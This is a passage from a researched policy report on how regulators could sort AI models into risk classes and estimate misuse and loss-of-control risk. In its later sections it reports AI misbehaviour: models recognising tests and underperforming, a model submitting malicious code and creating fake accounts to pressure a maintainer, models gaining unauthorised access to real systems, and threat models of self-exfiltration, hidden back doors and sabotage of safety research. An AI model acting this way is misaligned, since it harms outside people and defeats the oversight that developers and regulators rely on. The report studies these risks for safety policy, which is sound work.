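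No measure meets all four conditions. The main candidates are training compute, pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training), indices that combine many general tests into one number, and tests for specific dangerous abilities.

| Measure | What it predicts | Earliest answer | How a developer could game it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | General ability, roughly, among models built with similar methods | Before training | Stop just below the limit | An auditor with the developer's or cloud provider's records |
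| Pretraining loss | Strength of the raw model | End of pretraining, with forecasts earlier | Change the training data or the format of the test | An auditor with the raw model and a secret text |
| Capability index | General ability of the finished model | After post-training | Train the model for the tests | Anyone who can use the model |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Ability to cause or assist a specific harm | After post-training, sometimes well after | Test half-heartedly, or train the model to do badly | Specialists, some with security clearance |

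### Counting operations

A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ would take ten times the data, ten times the parameters, or a smaller increase in both. Developers plan these figures before training starts, so they can report them months before the model exists.

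Compute can serve as a proxy for danger because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. But the same amount of compute produces more capable models each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. The later model would be just as dangerous but would fall below California's threshold after one year and Europe's after two.

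Some of the best models already fall below California's compute threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. California's SB 53 doesn't count models of that size as frontier models, so their developers don't have to publish the report it requires with each new frontier model.

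Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. An outsider who relied on them could have wrongly concluded that the law covered a model. A regulator needs records from the developer or its cloud provider to apply the threshold correctly.

If legislators lowered the threshold every year to keep up with the most efficient companies, it would also catch many weak models, because developers with older methods use far more compute to get the same result. A threshold of 10²⁶ that was divided by six each year would fall to 4.6 × 10²³ after three years, which isn't far above the point where the EU's basic paperwork duties begin.

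A regulator could instead count "effective compute", the number of operations multiplied by an estimate of how efficiently the developer used them. This would track a model's ability better, but the estimate depends on trade secrets. The measure would therefore lose the main advantage of a raw count, which anyone with the records can calculate.

Compute thresholds also account poorly for some kinds of progress. A small model can learn from a larger one's answers, and a finished model can do better when users let it work longer on each problem. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a government could reasonably use it to decide which companies to watch, but it is a poor way to tell which of their models are dangerous.

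### How well a model predicts text

Pretraining loss measures the model itself, by how well it predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the token that actually follows had probability *p*, the loss at that point is −ln *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is near 0. The model's loss is the average over a text that was not in the training data, and lower is better.

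Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, *e* raised to the power of the loss. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. Once the loss reached about 0.76, the company's models began solving open problems in mathematics, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). With natural logarithms, which are usual for this measure, 0.99 converts to a perplexity of about 2.7. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose between 2.7 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.76 converts to about 2.1. (Some news reports call the loss figures themselves "perplexity".)

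OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published these figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He thinks most of the techniques that turn a raw model into a product only harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. A good predictor compresses text well because it can give short codes to likely tokens. At a loss of 0.99, each token takes about 1.4 bits to store, and at 0.76 about 1.1.

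Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. They would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims. Pachocki did not specify where the first limit should be. He proposed the limits to cap progress, but a regulator could use the same measurements to sort models into risk classes.

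Pachocki concedes four problems with perplexity. One is that developers' figures are hard to compare, because each company measures loss on its own private code and splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 800. If one company's software splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 800, the companies will report losses of 0.80 and 1.00 per token. A regulator could solve this by testing every model on the same secret text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

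Loss also isn't tied to the tests people use to make decisions. A regulator can't tell from a score of 0.76 whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which values. A regulator can match past values to past abilities, but needs to know which abilities will appear at the next value.

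Another problem is that nobody knows how low the loss can go. It can't reach zero, because some of what programmers write is arbitrary. A fall from 0.80 to 0.76 covers 13 per cent of the remaining distance if the lowest possible loss is 0.50, but 40 per cent if it is 0.70.

The last problem is that loss doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining, and most of the argument since November has been about this.

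### Seven times faster

OpenAI's figures also changed how some researchers see the pace of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, compared 13 OpenAI models scored on the same unseen code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the size of a training run, would have suggested a slowdown.

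The faster trend covers less than a year. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. He doubts this himself, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen code is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for that.

If the trend is real, loss gave a warning that training compute would have missed, since Kaplan credits most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. But before 2026, loss failed to reflect much of the progress in capability. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and from models that reason at length before they answer.

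### Similar loss, different ability

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and explaining what limits based on loss would miss. The table compares four OpenAI models by loss and by score on Anthropic's internal index of general ability. The figures come from Kaplan's article, as summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
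|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The gap is smaller among Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have almost identical losses and score 130, 133 and 140.

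A loss limit can rank models in the wrong order. If the boundary between two risk classes had been a loss of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have been in the stricter class and o3 in the looser one, although o3 was more capable. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have the same problem, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 passed it and o3 did not.

Kaplan also objects that developers under a limit could shift the number by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. If a rule capped only pretraining, Kaplan adds, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model rewarded for high scores can learn to get them in ways its developer never intended.

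The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, still supports limits on perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers a simple version in which developers train no model with a lower perplexity for at least a few months. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could easily build a shared dataset, which would make models' perplexities comparable. They worry less than Pachocki that perplexity isn't tied to specific dangers and that its floor is unknown, because these problems matter for deciding when to slow down, and they believe the time has already come.

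Larsen and colleagues worry more about cheating. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give Z a probability of zero, and because −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity on any text containing a Z would be infinite too. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones would be harder to judge, because a company that changes what its model learns to predict may be cheating or may have found a better method. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

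Larsen and colleagues also expect that, under a limit, developers would accumulate better training methods that they couldn't use on their largest runs. Someone might leak or steal these methods, and a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly. They would therefore limit research on pretraining methods too. Even then, they think post-training alone may already be enough to turn a current raw model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could most likely build smarter systems despite the cap.

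They conclude that the proposal would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judged compliance, though they prefer other ways of slowing progress. Pachocki did not name such a judge. The argument that an imperfect limit is better than none is persuasive for slowing the industry, because a cap that works half as well as hoped still gains some time. It is weaker for risk classes, because a model in the wrong class gets the wrong safeguards.

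Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity cap. Ivanov fitted a formula to data on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The formula predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its release date and the loss of its base model. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent of the 13.3-point yearly rise in the best open-weight scores. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that share is 35 to 75 per cent.

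The formula explains 90 per cent of the variation in scores, and the result hardly changes when Ivanov measures loss on web pages or other text instead of code. That partly addresses another of Ord's criticisms, that recent models look better on OpenAI's test because developers now train them on more code.

If closed models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure they do. The slowdown could be smaller, because developers would have a strong incentive to move staff and chips from pretraining to stages the cap didn't cover.

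Ivanov's estimate also suggests that in two years, a model just inside the boundary of a loss-based risk class would score about 14 points higher on Epoch's index than a model with the same loss does today. A regulator would therefore have to tighten a loss threshold regularly, just as it would a compute threshold.

### Testing general ability

Unlike compute and loss, tests of the finished model measure the combined effect of pretraining, post-training and any tools the model has. But a single test doesn't stay useful for long. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 per cent, and companies have stopped reporting the results.

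Composite indices get round this by linking old tests to new ones. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how Epoch AI's index uses item response theory, a statistical method that can compare people who sat different exams. Each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The method finds the values that best fit this formula:

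expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

If the steepness is 1, a model should score 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability, 73 per cent if it is one unit stronger, and 88 per cent if it is two units stronger. Models and benchmarks are on the same scale, so an evaluator can rate a model after running only some of the benchmarks, and can add harder ones as the old ones become too easy.

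Anthropic's index uses the same method but includes the company's own tests, so its scores aren't comparable with the public ones. To set risk classes with an index, a regulator would have to use a fixed list of tests and keep some of them secret so that developers couldn't train for them.

The choice of tests affects even basic conclusions about progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the top score on the public index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. But one of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* showed no acceleration. That measure came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on tasks like that.

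A ten-point difference also doesn't mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A regulator therefore can't space risk classes evenly along the index and assume the danger rises evenly too. It would have to find out what models at each level can do.

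The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster since February 2026, but two capability indices, Epoch's and MCI, show no similar change in trend. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss scores predictions one token at a time, whereas a benchmark task may take thousands of tokens of reasoning, so a model that predicts better won't necessarily do better on such tasks. METR presents this as a hypothesis and has reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual research.

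### Testing for specific dangers

General ability is only a rough guide to danger, especially for specialised models. Tests for dangerous capabilities measure the harmful ability itself, or something close to it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how such a test might work for a biological attack. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises the success rate. If 10 per cent succeed without the model and 30 per cent succeed with it, the model has tripled their chance of completing the simulated steps. This result is much more informative than a loss of 0.76, but it does not measure how many people the model would harm in practice.

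The disadvantage of testing a model's abilities is that the result comes late. Testers can examine unfinished versions, but the result that counts has to come from the model people will use. By then the weights exist, so someone could steal them, and the developer's staff may already be using the model. A trial with human novices adds time for recruitment, training and laboratory work. Further post-training can then make the result outdated. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss but very different abilities, so a risk class based on tests of GPT-4o would have been a poor guide to o1.

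A test that finds a dangerous ability is also stronger evidence than one that finds none. If the model helps novices complete a dangerous step, it has the ability. If it doesn't, the testers may have used poor prompts or given it too little time, or the model may have detected the test and performed below its ability. Recent models have become better at detecting when they are being tested.

Testers also have to decide whether to leave the safeguards on. If anyone can download a model's weights, testers should assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Toh and Jain conclude that a safety test of the original model reveals little about the versions other people make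 from it.

A model's risk class should depend on what the model can do without safeguards, because the class is meant to determine which safeguards are necessary. Safeguards do reduce the risk to the public from a model that stays on the company's servers. But if they counted toward the class, a developer could use good safeguards to get a model into a low class, and then remove them because models in that class don't need them.

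### A hazard scale for AI

A government that measures compute, loss and test scores also has to decide which results belong in which class. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal from November that names no author or sponsor, would give this job to the standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. Together they would define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, using one scale for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months.

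The proposal would also place a dedicated team of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would check during development whether each model's safeguards matched its risk. The Pentagon already stations staff in contractors' factories to watch weapons being made. The examiners' work would cover only national security, not business decisions or content moderation.

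These examiners would solve much of the problem of who can check. With full access, they could see compute records, measure loss on a secret text and run tests with the safeguards off. But the proposal does not define the levels or the results that would put a model in each one. Six months is a short time to settle that, given how little experts agree on testing.

The scale is based on the Energy Department's system for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. A nuclear facility is in hazard category 1 if an accident could have significant consequences off the site, category 2 if significant consequences could spread beyond the immediate area but not off the site, and category 3 if they would stay local. The classification starts from the amount of radioactive material in the facility and the effects of an uncontrolled release, before taking safeguards into account.

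Like a scale for radioactive material, an AI scale could classify models by the harm that could follow if the safeguards failed. But it would need a different measurement, because radioactive material comes in known quantities with known effects on the body, and no equivalent quantity exists for a model.

### Can one scale cover misuse and loss of control?

A scale based on possible harm could in principle compare any two dangers. If one model could help a criminal kill 10,000 people and another could kill as many after escaping its developer's control, both could be in the same class. The comparison is difficult because the two dangers depend on different things.

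The danger of misuse depends mainly on what a model can do for someone who wants to cause harm. The danger of losing control also depends on how the model behaves when nobody asks it to do harm, what access it has and whether its developer would notice. Two models with the same hacking ability can differ greatly in how often they break into a system without permission, and measuring compute, loss or a general index would not reveal the difference.

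Misuse and loss of control also need different safeguards. Identity checks and refusal training make it harder for a criminal to use a model for an attack. They would do little about an agent that breaks out of a test inside the company. That risk requires isolated computers and monitoring that can stop the agent. Protecting the weights against theft helps prevent misuse but does little about a model that its own developer can't control.

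A single number would hide these differences. Suppose a model rates 1 for biology, 1 for hacking and 4 for loss of control on a four-level scale. Its average is 2, so it would get moderate safeguards against all three dangers, which would be too weak for loss of control.

Toh and Jain rate a model on several axes, including capability, autonomy and field of use, and set its tier by its highest rating rather than an average. Their tiers control who may use a model, but the same rule would work for safeguards. The autonomy axis has five levels, ranging from systems that only answer direct prompts to systems that can acquire resources, create other agents or change the way they run. The two highest levels push a system towards the strictest tier even when its capability scores alone would not.

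If the highest-rating rule triggered every safeguard, a model that was dangerous only because of its hacking ability would also need expensive biological screening. It would be better to rate each danger separately on a common set of levels. The highest rating could determine general duties, such as outside inspection, while the rating for each danger determined the specific safeguards against it. The hacking model would then get strict isolation and monitoring but only light biological screening.

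One ability can raise more than one rating. Astra's hacking ability, for example, required safeguards against both criminals and the model itself. In such a case, the two ratings would rise together, but examiners would still have to check each set of safeguards.

### Combining early and late measures

The measures are useful at different times. Toh and Jain recommend using compute to set a minimum level of scrutiny, adding general benchmarks, and giving dangerous-capability tests the most weight for the top tier. High compute can then be a reason to examine a model, but a model that fails the later tests can't be exempted for using little compute. Koessler and colleagues gave similar advice in 2024.

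The compute cutoff used as a first filter should be low. Suppose developers finish 100 large models in a year, of which five are dangerous. A high cutoff selects ten models, including three of the dangerous ones, while a lower cutoff selects 40, including all five. The lower cutoff requires 30 more examinations, most of which will find nothing, but the higher one leaves two dangerous models unexamined. To keep costs down, the extra examinations could begin with a short set of tests.

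Compute alone would still miss efficient models and small specialised ones. A regulator could also include any model that scored close to the best on a general index, however little compute it used. It could also set a much lower compute limit for models trained mainly on biological data, as the Biden order did.

Once a model had passed the filter, its developer would protect the weights and plan the tests before training started. At the end of pretraining, an examiner would measure loss on the shared text. An unusually large fall in loss would put the model in a stricter provisional class until the tests were complete, but a small fall would not relax any requirement. The examiner would then test the finished model with safeguards off and rate it for each danger. The examiner would repeat these tests after further training, after the developer added powerful tools, or when the general index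 rose by a set amount.

Kaplan's suggestions would fill part of the remaining gap. Anthropic wants to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and it has offered to share data with OpenAI and others. The ability to evade monitoring is particularly relevant to loss of control, because a developer can't rely on monitoring that its model can evade. Kaplan also raised the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies.

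Toh and Jain compare three ways of assigning a model's risk class. Developers can assign it themselves, which is fast but leaves their judgement unverified. A legislature can write thresholds into law, which gives them authority but makes them imprecise and slow to change. Toh and Jain prefer the third, in which an independent body certifies each model against published criteria. The body could also update the tests without waiting for a new law.

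OpenAI's older models show how the combination would work. GPT-4.5's compute and low loss would have attracted early attention, but later tests could still have put it in a lower class than o3. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 would have looked almost the same at the end of pretraining. A rule that required new tests after every five-point rise on the general index would still have required retesting both o1 and o3.

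## How can a major risk be estimated before it has caused harm?

A risk class reflects what a model can do, which is only part of the danger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that safety standards define risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. A car insurer can estimate both from past claims. Nobody has such records for pandemics started with a chatbot's help, so an assessor has to break the disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply those probabilities together. Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of reactor accidents in much the same way.

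### From a test result to an estimate of harm

For deliberate misuse, the assessor has to:

1. describe a scenario, including who attacks, with what weapon, and which steps they must complete
2. estimate how many people or groups could plausibly attempt it
3. estimate what share of them try in a given year
4. estimate an attempt's chance of success, once without the model and once with it
5. estimate the harm a successful attack would do
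6. adjust the result for safeguards.

A capability test helps only with step 4. The other figures have to come from crime records, intelligence agencies, epidemiologists or guesswork.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people or groups could attempt a certain biological attack and 1 per cent of them try each year, which makes ten attempts a year. Without the AI model, 0.1 per cent of attempts would succeed, and with it, 0.5 per cent would.

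extra successes per year = actors × share attempting × (success with the model − success without it)

= 1,000 × 0.01 × (0.005 − 0.001) = 0.04

The model therefore adds one successful attack every 25 years on average. Over a decade, the chance of at least one successful attack rises from about 10 per cent to about 39 per cent. If a successful attack kills 10,000 people on average, the model adds 400 expected deaths a year. Safeguards that denied the model's help to three-quarters of the attackers would cut those added deaths to 100 a year.

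The next table shows what happens to the 0.04 if one estimate is wrong by a factor of ten and the others are right.

| Input (original estimate) | Extra successes a year if the true value is ten times lower | If it is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors (1,000) | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Share attempting each year (1%) | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Success without the model (0.1%) | 0.049 | −0.05 |
| Success with the model (0.5%) | −0.005 | 0.49 |

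A negative result would mean that the model makes attackers less likely to succeed, perhaps by giving them bad advice. It may also be a sign that one of the two success rates is wrong.

Errors in the inputs also multiply. If the number of actors and the share attempting an attack could each be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the result could be anywhere from one extra attack in 2,500 years to four a year.

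Using a single best guess for each input can also make the risk look too small. If the assessor thinks 1, 10 and 100 attempts a year are equally likely, the middle value is 10 but the average is 37. The expected number of extra successes is then about 0.15 a year, rather than the 0.04 calculated from the middle value. Most of that risk comes from the possibility of 100 attempts a year, which is far above the middle guess.

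The formula also assumes that the model doesn't change how many people try. If twice as many people tried because attacks were easier, there would be 20 attempts a year and 0.1 successes, compared with 0.01 without the model. The increase would be 0.09, more than double the original answer.

### Where the inputs come from

The most direct evidence for step 4 is an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with a model and others without one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that the research group Active Site ran in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The group randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The novices worked on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

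Of the novices with a model, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without one. Only nine people completed it in total, too few to tell whether the groups differ. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a pooled analysis estimated that success on a typical task was 1.4 times as likely with a model, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If five steps in a row each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would become about five times as likely to succeed. The trial is therefore compatible with no uplift and with an uplift as large as the one in the invented example.

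Written tests have given more alarming results. In a small trial reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25 per cent, and those with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent. But carrying out a plan also takes manual skill and the experience to notice a contaminated culture, so a rise in plan scores probably overstates the rise in successful attacks.

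Both trials used models from 2025, which are now far behind the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying more recently that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials". Amodei added that Anthropic had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. This is some evidence on step 3, since it suggests that some people are trying, but he gave no figures an assessor could use.

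Outsiders can rarely check such trials. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidential inversion", in which the claims that matter most are the hardest to reproduce. When a company announces that outside testers found no weapons uplift above its threshold, it almost never publishes the test protocol or its reasons for the threshold.

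Vishwarupe and colleagues propose letting researchers show a test to a confidential panel when publishing it would be dangerous. If even the panel could not safely see it, researchers could still mention the result in a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but could not cite it as evidence that a model was below a threshold. Regulators could apply the same rule to the evidence they accept.

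#### Asking experts

Where no trial is possible, an assessor can ask specialists for probabilities, a method called expert elicitation. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

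Most of the experts thought models would not reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by the time the institute published the survey. That is a reason to distrust the experts' timelines, though it doesn't refute their estimate of the danger. Their median estimate fell back to 0.4 per cent if models had strong protections and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

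These forecasts are hard to score. Whether the true chance of an epidemic is 1.5 per cent a year or 0.3 per cent, the most likely outcome over 20 years is no epidemic.

#### Modelling cyberattacks

Hacking is easier to model, because attacks happen every day and leave records of their targets, methods and costs. The nonprofit SaferAI built nine models of AI-assisted attacks for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Each splits an attack into stages, such as getting into a network and moving through it. SaferAI then estimated how an AI system that can solve test problems of a given difficulty would change how many attackers there are, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do.

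SaferAI used estimates from human experts and from language models prompted to act as experts, and gave each input a range of values. It then repeatedly drew values from those ranges and calculated the harm for each draw. Because the inputs are so uncertain, the resulting spread of possible losses is more informative than a single figure. But the spread is only as reliable as the ranges, and the language models may have the same blind spots as the people whose writing they learned from.

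### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

In the invented example, the model adds 0.04 successes a year, bringing the total to 0.05. The added amount is the marginal risk, and it is the right figure for deciding whether withholding one model would make anyone safer. If a textbook or a rival's model gives attackers the same help, withholding the new model will not save lives.

This argument becomes a problem when every developer uses it. Suppose two companies release models on the same day that are equally helpful to attackers. If either company withdrew its model, attackers would use the other one, so each model has a marginal risk of zero, even though the two together account for all of the extra attacks.

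The invented example also shows how much total risk can grow when the baseline shifts with each release. Suppose each new model raises the attackers' success rate by a tenth over the best model already on the market. The first release adds 0.001 successes a year. After 17 releases, the success rate has risen from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent and the public faces the full 0.04 extra successes a year, although no single release added more than 0.005.

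A fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools in OpenAI's biological threshold, prevents this. But the comparison gets harder to test over time, because researchers would have to find people who can work as if it were still 2021. A regulator could also estimate the total risk from all developers' models together. A single company can't do that well because it doesn't have its rivals' data.

### Why loss of control is harder to estimate

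When the concern is that a model will act against its developer, the assessor treats the model as the attacker in the calculation. The assessor then needs to know how often the model gets an opportunity to do serious harm, how often it would take that opportunity, and how likely people are to stop it in time.

Models have broken into outside systems, but none has caused a catastrophe by escaping human control, so there is no base rate for estimating that risk. A clean record only limits how high the failure rate could be. If a model completes a number of independent tasks without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about three divided by that number. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million at that confidence takes about three million tasks without a failure. A company that then ran a billion tasks could still see up to 1,000 failures.

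That rule assumes the test tasks are a fair sample of real tasks. This stops being true if the model can tell the two apart, and Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly can.

In another invented example, an assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency. If the tests would expose such a tendency nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. If the model recognises most of the tests, so that they would expose the tendency only two times out of ten, an identical test report lowers the chance to about 8 per cent.

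#### Better behaviour, or a better guess that it was a test?

A test in the summer of 2026 led to this dispute. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found that no harm resulted.

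When the institute replayed the scenario, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also mentioned more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The newer models should also be safer in real use if the cause was training, but they may not be if it was awareness of the test.

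Nine in 43 is about 21 per cent, but an assessor can't treat that as a base rate for ordinary use. The exercise rewarded hacking and ran without safeguards, and most customers don't ask for hacking.

#### Relying on the developer's own monitoring

Outsiders usually learn about a model's misbehaviour from the company that made it, and only if the company notices. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth case, dating from January, while gathering files for METR, as Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

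Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The wider search found the same four cases and no others of similar or worse severity. This is much better evidence than the first search gave, but the reviewer was also Claude, which could overlook or excuse the behaviour of a similar model.

Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. A security specialist's blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), notes that Anthropic had only recently discovered an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to block chemical and biological misuse. Any risk estimate from those months that assumed the classifier was working was too low.

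Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks the science of loss of control is still at an early stage. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. She also thinks it is hard to say confidently how high the risk could be even a few months ahead, because AI systems might suddenly speed up the research that produces their successors.

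Cotra finds companies' safety claims "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. She therefore wants outside investigators to spend less time checking them and more time producing their own evidence. They would publish this evidence as fully as possible so that other scientists could draw their own conclusions.

### METR's review of Anthropic's estimate

The best example of a loss-of-control estimate that outsiders have examined is in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. It covers the models the company had on 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic used only internally. Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could help cause a catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, hiding a back door in code for a later model to use, copying itself out of the company, and distorting decisions inside a major government.

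Anthropic divides misalignment into known misalignment, hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general, and hidden misalignment that appears only in particular situations. It assesses each kind in broadly the same way, by considering whether the problem exists, how much harm it could do, and whether the company would catch it in time. This is the same multiplication as in the misuse example, but with words instead of numbers. For instance, Anthropic thinks it "somewhat likely" that it would prevent a catastrophe if its models had general hidden misalignment.

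The overall rating is "low". In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from the company's models at the time "very low, but not fully negligible". So the estimate has risen, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold.

Most of Anthropic's argument depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight without leaving traces. Anthropic has seen no sign of severe hidden misalignment and treats this as evidence that there is none. That is reasonable only if the company would have noticed the signs. Anthropic concedes that it may underestimate how good its models are at concealment and how often they recognise tests.

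In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They reached this view mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well.

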